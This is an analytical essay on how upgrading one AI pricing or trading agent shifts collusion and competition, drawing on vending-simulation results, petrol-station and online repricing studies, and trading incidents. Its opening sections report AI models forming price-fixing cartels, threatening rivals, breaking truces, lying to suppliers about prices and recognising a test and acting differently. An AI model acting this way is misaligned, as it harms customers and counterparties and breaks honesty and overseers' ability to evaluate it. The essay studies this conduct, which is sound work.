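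Opus 4.8 was still willing to fix prices. In one game it agreed to a rival's proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". But Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

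Opus 4.8 was also worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and it often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and kept its price there even after sales stopped. A rival watching only prices could have taken this for an attempt to get competitors to raise their prices too.

The next Claude model reversed the trend. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games, in which Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that large would appear about 10% of the time.

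Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. The share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high, so email volume does not fully explain the difference in collusion.

Cooperation also rose and fell across versions of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 joined the February cartel, according to Claude World. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation in June, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor in July, and GPT-6 Sol did not collude in September.

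### What a broken promise is worth

In July, when all three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026).

Suppose that 90 people a day want a drink and always choose the cheapest, and that each machine holds enough for all of them. At $2.15, each agent sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50 a day. On the day it cheats, Sol sells 90 bottles at $2.14 and earns $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If its rivals then drop to $1.50 and stay there, Sol forgoes the $19.50 a day it used to earn, which cancels the gain in two days. If they only match the new price, all three earn $19.20 a day, so Sol forgoes 30 cents a day and the gain lasts 127 days.

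Undercutting a rival that only matches price cuts is therefore profitable, and it remains profitable at $2.14, $2.13 and every price below. It takes 65 one-cent cuts to get from $2.15 down to cost. This is one way an arrangement can turn into a price war even though no single cut looks aggressive.

The example overstates the gain from undercutting if the machines run out of stock. Sol had told the others that all three would sell out within a couple of days at the agreed price. If that was true, undercutting mostly let Sol sell its bottles sooner.

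Price wars in the Arena can also push agents back towards agreement. Fable 5 considered proposing a price-fixing deal to a rival because "penny wars" were squeezing both of them. Opus 4.8 tried to preserve an agreement with threats. When a competitor cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that it and a third agent had much deeper reserves and would outlast the competitor in a full price war. It then promised to keep its own prices steady if the competitor restored its old ones. This is a trigger strategy announced in advance. The threat is believable only if the agent making it can afford the war, so an upgrade that leaves one agent with more cash could strengthen its position before a price war starts.

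Opus 5 broke 11 truces over its six July games, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. An agent that makes more truces has more to break, so Opus 5 may not have broken the largest share of its truces. With 11 broken truces in six games, at least one game had more than one, either one after another or on different products, so rivals kept making deals in games with an agent that broke them.

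### Did collusion pay?

Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the single-player test, where it had no competitors to collude with or betray. Some reports of the July round wrongly say it won the competition with that amount. Vending Times (2026), for example, gives the figure as its average balance in the competition. TechFeed reports Arena balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

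The next table compares the two tests, using September figures from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
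| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Opus 5 colluded in every game and lost the most from having rivals, while Opus 5.5 never colluded and lost the least. I wouldn't conclude much from this, because the two faced different opponents and an agent's balance also depends on how well it buys, stocks its machine and handles refunds. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still finished ahead.

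The table shows that Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5 in the single-player test. Giving up cartels cannot explain this difference, because a game with one seller has no one to form a cartel with.

GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 in June without accepting any invitations to join a cartel. But a seller can refuse to join a cartel without competing hard. If two rivals agree to charge $2.50, an outsider can charge $2.49 and take most of their customers while earning nearly the full cartel margin. DeepSeek sellers profited in a similar way from Gemini's high prices in Lee's pricing market. An upgraded rival that refuses on principle to fix prices could therefore be worse for an incumbent's business than one that agrees and sticks to the agreement.

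### Does more reasoning make a model less cooperative?

Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and two studies from 2025 found that this made models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado used a game much like Muralidharan and colleagues' group fund, except that each player either keeps 100 points or puts them all into the pool, which then doubles. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its reasoning model o1 contributed 20% of the time. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step cut its contributions by about half.

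In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents play a repeated game. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group without sanctions, then decided how much to contribute. Several ordinary models sustained high contributions, while the o1 models struggled to cooperate.

These experiments used models from 2024. Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in their training as well as in how long they reason, so comparing the same model with and without the step-by-step prompt better isolates the effect of reasoning.

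The Arena shows that reasoning can lead a model toward collusion or away from it. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". A developer therefore can't predict which to expect just from knowing that a new version reasons more.

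Long reasoning can also affect cooperation through memory. Opus 4.8 did much better in the single-player test when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At Max it produced about five times as much reasoning, which filled its working memory and forced it to condense its records more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects this made it forget things sooner. In Cahyono's code-checking task, agents with short memories abandoned their arrangement soon after the reward stopped. A seller that keeps condensing its records might also lose track of who promised what and break an agreement unintentionally.

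### Why a version number is a poor guide

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.6 behaved almost alike in its balanced condition, despite being generations apart, while models from different providers differed widely. The Arena results, however, show large differences between neighbouring Claude versions. The gap between two version numbers is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, and the size of the change may depend on the task.

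A model's score doesn't predict its behavior any better than its version does. GPT-6 Astra has the highest single-player balance of any model, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol comes second and is the first GPT model Andon Labs has caught lying to suppliers. Opus 5 comes third.

A good result on a general honesty test is not much more reassuring. Five days before the reports of Opus 5's cartels and broken truces, Anthropic announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed.

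An upgraded model can also treat one group better while still treating another badly. Opus 5.5 stopped joining cartels, which helps customers, but it still refused them refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused, but Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. If a seller upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, its rivals would therefore lose a cartel partner, but its suppliers would still be given false quotes.

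A model's reasons for refusing to collude may also affect whether it refuses in other markets. Andon Labs found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused on ethical grounds, whereas Opus 4.8, when it declined, seemed to do so to avoid punishment. Agents in the Arena can report each other for unfair behaviour. Without that option, Opus 4.8 might stop declining, while Sonnet 4.5 might still refuse.

Some models also suspect that the market is fake. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that it was taking a test and had read the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and came 12th in the single-player test. A model that suspects a test might collude because it thinks no real customers will be harmed, or behave well because it thinks someone is grading it. An owner would learn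 little from either behavior about how the model would treat real rivals.

The number of games is small, but if Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had been equally likely to collude, there would be less than a 1% chance of Opus 5 colluding in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. A bigger problem is that Andon Labs changed the other contestants along with the Claude model. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a price floor itself. Opus 5.5 played against two models that did not collude either, so it may have had much less reason to collude.

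A closer test of an upgrade would keep GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the game and replace only Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, preferably halfway through the year, when the three already have a history of truces and betrayals. This would show whether Opus 5.5 keeps the promises Opus 5 made, and whether the other two agents trust it after Opus 5 broke so many.

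## What happened in retail markets when one seller changed its pricing software?

In hundreds of German postcodes, one of two petrol stations adopted pricing software and its only rival did not, whereas Andon Labs changed several contestants at once between rounds of its vending game. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that profit margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted the software.

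### Finding the stations that changed

The software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred this from prices. German stations must report every price change within a minute, which gave the researchers detailed prices for about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary of a study they co-wrote, Clark and Ershov (2023) list four signs that a station had adopted pricing software: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week when the station's behavior changed most sharply. If at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most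 of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

In a 2021 draft of the study, which used three signs, Assad and colleagues report that stations with a sharp change in how often they changed prices went from six changes a day to nine. Stations with a sharp change in response time cut it from 64 minutes to 54.

Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so simply comparing them with other stations would be misleading. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. If a brand's headquarters pays for training or equipment, that makes its stations more likely to adopt for a reason unrelated to their local markets.

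### One adopter or two

Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by about 15% on average after adoption. In markets with two or three stations, they rose by almost 40% when every station adopted. Bichler and colleagues quote 28% for two-station markets, which comes from an earlier draft. That draft includes the timing for two-station markets, where the average margin without adoption was 8.4 cents a litre.

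| Change in the market's average margin, in cents a litre | One station adopted | Both adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First six months | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Months seven to twelve | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| After a year | −0.1 | +3.9 |

Only the last figure in the right-hand column is statistically significant at the 5% level. When both stations adopted, the pump price rose by an average of 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

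Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning not to compete. If the software had been bad at competing, margins should have jumped at once and then fallen as it improved. In markets with two adopters, the chance that a station answered a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but there was no similar change for price rises. The station that usually charged more in these markets had undercut its rival on about 10% of days, but it almost stopped doing so.

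The first adoption in a two-station market resembles an upgrade, because one seller replaces its pricing method and the other does not. On average, prices did not collapse or rise. The rival's margin did not change significantly either, so there is no sign that the adopter gained at its expense. However, the data cover prices, not sales, so an adopter could have won customers without affecting either station's margin. We also don't know how many of these pairs had a tacit arrangement that the upgrade could have broken.

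In 69 markets, one station adopted first and the other followed later. The second adoption seems to make the difference to drivers, perhaps because the first adopter risks little by undercutting its rival until that rival can also respond quickly.

### How far to trust the petrol result

The figures for two adopters come from only about 100 markets, few of which the researchers could follow for long. The 3.9-cent rise after a year has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 7.4 cents. For one adopter, the interval after a year is −0.7 to +0.5 cents, so a large effect is unlikely. But when the researchers pooled all periods, the interval was −2.4 to +0.8 cents, and a fall of 2.4 cents would be more than a quarter of the margin.

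Nobody has confirmed which stations used which software. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i had been available to stations since that summer, but a2i told the researchers that the company was never active in Germany. A station may have changed its pricing for another reason, such as a new manager or a new policy at headquarters. A policy that a brand introduced alongside the software would also undermine the method of predicting a station's adoption from the brand's other stations.

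The faster responses to price cuts are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used response time to identify adopters. The method does not explain why stations followed price cuts more often but did not follow price rises more often.

Two stations may also have rented their software from the same vendor. Margins could then have risen because one company was setting both prices, not because two separate algorithms had learned to cooperate. If so, an incumbent should expect a different result if its upgraded rival uses a different vendor's software.

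### Why a faster rival can raise both prices

The petrol stations already changed their prices several times a day, so those that adopted the software gained only a modest advantage in speed. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online retailers whose pricing speeds differed much more. In their model, one fast seller can raise prices throughout a market without any threat of punishment.

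Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by $3. If the rival cuts its price from $20 to $17, the retailer cuts its own from $17 to $14. The rival earns less on each sale and is still $3 more expensive, so it has little reason to cut.

The faster seller does not need to commit to a fixed gap. Suppose that two sellers in the logit pricing market used to set their prices at the same time, and one of them now reprices every hour while the other can change its price only on Sundays. During the week, the faster seller can treat the slower one's price as fixed and choose its own most profitable response. The slower seller knows this when it sets its price on Sunday, so it chooses the price that will earn it the most after the faster seller has responded. The demand formula gives these results if the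 faster seller responds almost at once:

| | Both set prices at the same time | One seller responds almost at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower seller's price | 1.47 | 1.64 |
| Faster seller's price | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Slower seller's profit | 0.223 | 0.237 |
| Faster seller's profit | 0.223 | 0.295 |

Suppose the slower seller cuts its price from 1.64 to 1.50. If the faster seller stayed at 1.55, the cut would raise the slower seller's profit from 0.237 to 0.254. But the faster seller responds by dropping to 1.48, which leaves the slower one with 0.227 for the rest of the week. If the slower seller instead raises its price from 1.47, the faster seller raises its price too, so the slower seller loses fewer customers than it would if its rival had kept its price the same.

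The faster seller only partly matches its rival's price increase because it earns more by staying a little cheaper. Both sellers gain from the speed upgrade, but the upgraded one gains about five times as much.

Neither seller in this example is passing up a profitable price cut or punishing the other, even though the profit index of 0.38 could pass for moderate collusion. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that regulators have concentrated on collusion, although a single firm with a superior algorithm can start this kind of harm to consumers.

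If the two sellers had instead been keeping to the monopoly price, the upgrade could make their arrangement less stable. Brown and MacKay point out that higher profits under competition make punishment less severe. In this example, the upgraded seller would earn 0.295 after the arrangement broke, rather than the 0.223 it would have earned without the upgrade. Under grim trigger, the weekly discount factor it needs to keep to the monopoly price rises from 0.39 to 0.64, which most sellers would still be patient enough to meet.

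### What the online price gaps show

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from the five largest online sellers of those drugs in the United States from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one did so once a day, and two did so once a week, early on Sunday morning. Their 2021 manuscript compares the retailers' prices for identical products.

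| Retailer | How often it could change prices | Average price compared with the fastest retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Within the hour (fastest) | – |
| B | Within the hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Daily | 9.6% higher |
| D | Weekly | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly | 33% higher |

The fast retailers also seemed to react to the slow ones. In the three days after retailer D changed a product's price, A made 13% more changes to its own price for that product than it otherwise would have, and B made 34% more. The responses took about two to three days, so a price cut by D could win customers in the meantime. In the model, such a delay brings prices closer to the competitive level.

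Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to these retailers and estimate that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumer surplus by 4%. But they did not observe any retailer before and after an upgrade, so the retailers that update prices weekly might charge more for other reasons, such as having customers who are less sensitive to price. They found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main cause of the price gaps.

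In the model, if the slower seller upgrades just enough to reprice as often as its rival, prices return to the competitive level. But if both sellers use rules that respond automatically to each other's prices, prices can stay high and even reach the monopoly level.

The second prediction fits the German result for two adopters. But the model also predicts a rise when only one seller has better technology, and Assad and colleagues looked for this rise and did not find it. The speed difference may have been too small, since response time fell only from 64 minutes to 54, a tiny change compared with the gap between hourly and weekly pricing.

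Lee notes that both studies examine an algorithm's presence or speed, not its disposition. They therefore provide little evidence about the effect of replacing one fast agent with another that is more inclined to undercut or cooperate.

### When repricing software starts a price war

On Amazon, one seller's adoption of pricing software had a more visible effect. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* followed merchants as they began using repricing tools, which automatically adjust a merchant's price in response to competitors. The adopters' prices fell by about 17% and market prices by about 10%.

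This agrees with Brown and MacKay's finding that the seller with faster technology charges less, but here the other sellers' prices did not rise. An incumbent that had relied on its rivals not changing their prices would have lost from the upgrade, while buyers gained.

To end these price wars, companies that sell repricing tools developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price to get competitors to raise theirs. Musolff finds that these strategies often succeed.

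Suppose two merchants both use software that undercuts the other by one cent, with a minimum price of $11. Their prices eventually fall to $11 and stay there. One merchant then installs a new version that raises its price to $20 every night. The other's software follows by raising its price to $19.99, because its only instruction is to be one cent cheaper. The two then resume undercutting each other. If one of them cuts its price every 15 minutes, the price falls by 96 cents in a day, to $19.04, before the next reset to $20.

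Buyers pay almost twice as much as before, even though the merchants keep undercutting each other. The incumbent did not change its software or agree to anything. Its price rises because its rule is to beat its rival's price, which is now higher. Resetting would fail if the incumbent's software kept its price at $11, because the incumbent would then take most of the sales until the other merchant gave up.

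### Predicting who will follow

A seller can reduce the risk of leading a price rise if it can predict which rivals will follow. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges in an antitrust case that Amazon did this with an algorithm called Project Nessie. According to the account of the complaint in *新江湖演义* (观潮Guanchao, 2026), the algorithm predicted whether other retailers were likely to follow a price rise, then determined whether to raise the price of certain products first. The FTC alleges that this brought Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit.

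Amazon disputes this account. It has said the tool was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it abandoned the tool years ago because the project did not work as intended. As of October 2026, the claims about Nessie were still unproven in court.

The two-seller market shows why such a prediction would be useful. At the competitive price of 1.47, each seller earns 0.223. If one raises its price to 1.64 and the other keeps its price at 1.47, the first earns 0.201. If the other matches the increase, both earn 0.286. If either outcome would last equally long, raising the price increases the first seller's expected profit only when the chance of being matched is above about 26%.

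A seller that knows only the average chance, across all its products, that rivals will follow a price increase might never try one. An upgraded agent that can pick out the products where rivals usually follow could raise only those prices. The incumbents would earn more as well, so they would have no reason to resist, and buyers would pay more.

### The textbook that cost $23 million

Automatic reactions can also push prices far above what either seller would want. In 2011, one Amazon seller's software set the price of a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Brown and MacKay mention the case as an example of pricing that was not an equilibrium.

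Each rule looks harmless alone. The first keeps a seller slightly cheaper than its rival, and the second keeps a seller about 27% more expensive. Together, they multiply both prices in every full round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

If the more expensive copy starts at $100, the cheaper seller sets its price at $99.83 and the other seller then raises its price to $126.84. Prices double about every three rounds. The more expensive copy costs about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $11,600 after 20 and $1.35 million after 40. After 52 rounds, it passes $23 million, roughly the price the real copy reached. At one round a day, this would take less than two months.

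Changing either seller's rule reverses the spiral if the product of the two multipliers falls below 1. If the cheaper seller keeps its rule, the other must multiply by less than 1.0017. With 0.99, for example, the product is about 0.988, and prices fall by about 1.2% per round. If the more expensive seller keeps its rule, the cheaper one must multiply by less than 0.787. In either case, prices would keep falling towards zero unless a seller had a minimum price.

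The textbook case involved two fixed pricing rules and no upgrade, but it shows how an upgrade could start an escalation, if the new agent's response to the incumbent's price pushed the product of the two sellers' multipliers above 1. An upgrade could also end an escalation. If the cheaper seller had installed software that capped its price at $130, the other seller's price would have stopped at $165.18 under its unchanged rule.

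## What do trading incidents and speed upgrades show?

Programs on financial exchanges respond to each other in a fraction of a second, so a spiral like the one that drove up the price of the fly book can start and end within minutes. Two trading accidents show how fast automated trading can go wrong, although only one of them began with a software change. Markets where only some traders bought a faster connection more closely resemble the upgrade of a single agent.

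### Knight Capital's faulty update

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a botched software update cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

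Knight's order router took each customer order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the original one. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code for it. This code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

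Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In the days before the launch, a technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed.

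When the market opened, customer orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg on. Without its counter, Power Peg kept trading after it had filled those orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

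Knight's staff made the problem worse by trying to undo the update. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. Going back to an old version does not always restore the old situation. It might not for a kettle seller that reinstalls its previous agent after a price war, because the incumbents' expectations will have changed.

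The incident is weak evidence that a more capable agent breaks an arrangement. The new code worked wherever Knight had installed it, and the function that failed was at least nine years old. The SEC did not describe any restraint between Knight and other traders that could have broken. Prices moved sharply in some shares, including by more than 10% in 37 shares where Knight did more than half of the trading. But the volume of Knight's orders was enough to cause this without rivals reacting to each other.

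Knight's experience is more useful as a warning about partial upgrades. One risk is deleting a punishment rule that looks like dead code. Knight made the opposite mistake and left dead code where new instructions could activate it. A pricing agent that combined a new model with a leftover rule could behave in ways incumbents had never seen from either version, and they might mistake the malfunction for an attack.

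### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The trouble began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, which says that a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

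High-frequency traders, which use very fast programs to buy and sell all day, were among the first buyers. They hold few contracts at any one time. Kirilenko and colleagues put 16 accounts in this group, and in the four days studied, those accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. When the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought, many of the buyers were other high-frequency traders. In 14 seconds just before the market hit bottom, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. The official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, calls this a "hot potato" effect.

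All this trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded to higher volume by sending more sell orders, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. A simple calculation shows how such a loop could grow. Suppose that ordinary trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times. Then

volume this minute = 10,000 + m × 0.09 × volume last minute

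If m is 5, volume settles at about 18,200 contracts a minute. If m is 12, the multiplier is 1.08, and volume keeps growing until something interrupts it. The tipping point is just above 11. The booksellers' pricing rules formed the same kind of loop. These values of m are invented, so the example does not show that the loop on 6 May passed the tipping point.

By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still place and cancel orders. Over the next 23 minutes, the price rose 6.4%.

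Outsiders also suffered. In the wider stock market, more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

None of the main explanations of the crash involves an upgrade, and the traders had no known arrangement to restrain themselves. The crash is still useful evidence on escalation, because the fast traders took part in it without doing anything unusual. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' buying and selling kept the same relationship to the price while the market was falling. An upgraded agent and the incumbents could likewise start a spiral even if each followed a sensible rule. Sellers in an online shop have no exchange to pause them, so the spiral would continue until an owner or the marketplace stepped in.

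### Who caused the crash?

CME Group (2010), which operates the exchange, defended the fund whose selling featured in the official report. It pointed out that the fund made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising again. These figures make it hard to blame the fall on the size of the fund's sales alone. The fund's program could still have triggered the crash, because most of the later trading in a feedback loop comes from other participants.

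In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao later admitted to manipulating the E-mini market on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

Eric Aldrich and Greg Laughlin of UC Santa Cruz and Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, a former SEC commissioner (Fortune, 2016), agreed that Sarao had spoofed but concluded that the crash could have happened without him (UC Santa Cruz, *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'*, 2016). They put more weight on the fund's sales, the nervous market that day and delays of up to 90 seconds in reporting trades. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, also concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit.

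The experts still disagreed years later, even though they could examine the timing of individual trades. Four kettle sellers would have far less evidence. If a price war broke out a week after one of them upgraded its agent, the others might blame the new agent even if a supplier's discount or a rival's pricing error had started it.

### A faster connection for those who pay

In September 2012, the Stockholm stock exchange offered a faster connection, for an extra fee, to traders who already kept their servers next to its own (a service known as colocation). In *Trading Fast and Slow*, Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015) could identify which of these traders upgraded.

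Most of the traders who upgraded were market makers, who offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The gap, called the spread, is a cost to everyone who trades with them. Market makers lose money when a better-informed trader accepts an outdated offer, a loss called adverse selection, and they widen the spread to cover it. A faster connection helps them withdraw outdated offers in time. It also makes it easier to manage the shares they have accumulated, and Brogaard and colleagues consider this the main reason trading conditions improved.

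| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average spread on a trade of 500,000 kronor | 420 kronor | 412 kronor |
| Average trade size needed to move the price | 761,000 kronor | 822,000 kronor |

The gains were small. The spread fell by 2%, and the amount on offer at the best prices rose by 8%. But trading conditions improved even for traders who had no server at the exchange. If the market makers had been tacitly keeping spreads wide, the narrower spread could mean that their arrangement had weakened. But lower costs explain the narrower spread without any such arrangement, so the study is better evidence of how a speed upgrade affects outsiders than of how it affects market makers' restraint.

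Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, followed 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014, a period that included the 2012 upgrade and an earlier one in 2011. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after an upgrade did better than those that moved down. Performance depended on a firm's speed relative to its rivals rather than its absolute speed, so a firm that kept the same equipment could fall behind when a competitor bought something faster.

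The five fastest firms, and especially the single fastest, earned substantially more than the others. They did not earn more per krona traded, but their speed let them reach more of the profitable opportunities first. Only one trader can take a given outdated offer, whereas in the pricing markets described earlier, a slower retailer could profit from a faster rival's presence.

The advantage also lasted. Revenue stayed concentrated among a few firms over the five years, even though new firms joined and the fastest traders became much faster. Baron and colleagues found that newcomers were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

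### When rain slowed the fastest traders

A natural experiment suggests that investors can also lose from unequal speed. Some US trading firms send price information between Chicago and the New York area by microwave, which is faster than cable but works badly in heavy rain or snow. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) compared trading when the links were working with trading when bad weather disrupted them. Adverse selection and trading costs fell during the disruptions, when the fastest firms lost their advantage.

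Trading became cheaper in Stockholm when some traders got faster, and in the United States when the fastest traders slowed down. Both results can be right if the traders used their speed differently. The traders who upgraded in Stockholm were mainly market makers protecting their own offers, while a trader with a microwave link can use it to accept other traders' offers before they can cancel.

Kirilenko and colleagues give an example of how fast traders can profit in this way. The last buyers at an index level of 1,000.00 want a total of 100 contracts, and sellers keep arriving. Fast traders sell these buyers 100 contracts, then immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back for a quarter of a point less. At $50 a point, they make $1,250, and the slower buyers hold contracts that have just lost value. In the three days before the flash crash, fast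 traders made 34% of the purchases in which the buyer accepted an existing offer. For the last 100 contracts at the old price before a price rise, their share of such purchases was 58%.

The same distinction between capability and disposition makes language-model upgrades hard to predict. A faster agent can improve or worsen the terms for everyone else, and they cannot predict which from its connection speed.

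### Why everyone upgrades and nobody gets ahead

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often traders race for the same opportunity. Ordinary market data show only the winner's trade, so they obtained messages from the London Stock Exchange that also included the losers' failed attempts.

Shares of the largest companies each had about one race per minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about half of the smallest price change allowed, but races made up about a fifth of all trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating them would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

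Six firms accounted for more than 80% of race wins and losses. A small example shows why such firms keep paying for faster equipment. Suppose two equally fast traders compete for opportunities worth 100 a day, and better equipment costs 20 a day. The faster trader wins every race, and traders with the same equipment win half each. The table shows what one trader earns.

| | Rival keeps its old equipment | Rival upgrades |
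| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its old equipment | 50 | 0 |
| Upgrades | 80 | 30 |

A firm earns more by upgrading, whatever its rival does. But once both have upgraded, each again wins half of the races and earns 30 instead of 50. The 40 they lose between them goes to whoever sells the equipment. Baron and colleagues call the harm that one firm's upgrade does to its rivals' ranking a "positional externality".

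The two traders could do better by tacitly agreeing not to upgrade. By the same formula as for price cuts, grim trigger can sustain this agreement if the discount factor is at least (80 − 50)/(80 − 30) = 0.6, where a period is the time the rival needs to catch up. Most firms are patient enough for that, even if catching up takes several months. But a firm cannot easily see how fast its rivals are, and a new entrant has no reason to respect the agreement. The fastest firms in Sweden did not refrain from upgrading, since their reaction times fell substantially during the five years of the study.

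Upgrades to pricing or negotiating agents need not cancel out in this way. When both sides of Liang and Xu's supply negotiations moved to the stronger model, the seller got better terms than before. Two equally upgraded agents keep their old positions only if the outcome depends only on rank, as in a race.

### AI traders that hold back

Fast traders in a race take every opportunity they can reach. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied a different kind of trading, in which restraint can raise profits. Their simulated traders have private information about an asset's value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Trading more heavily reveals more of their information through the price and leaves less profit. Although they could not communicate, the traders learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would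 have under competition.

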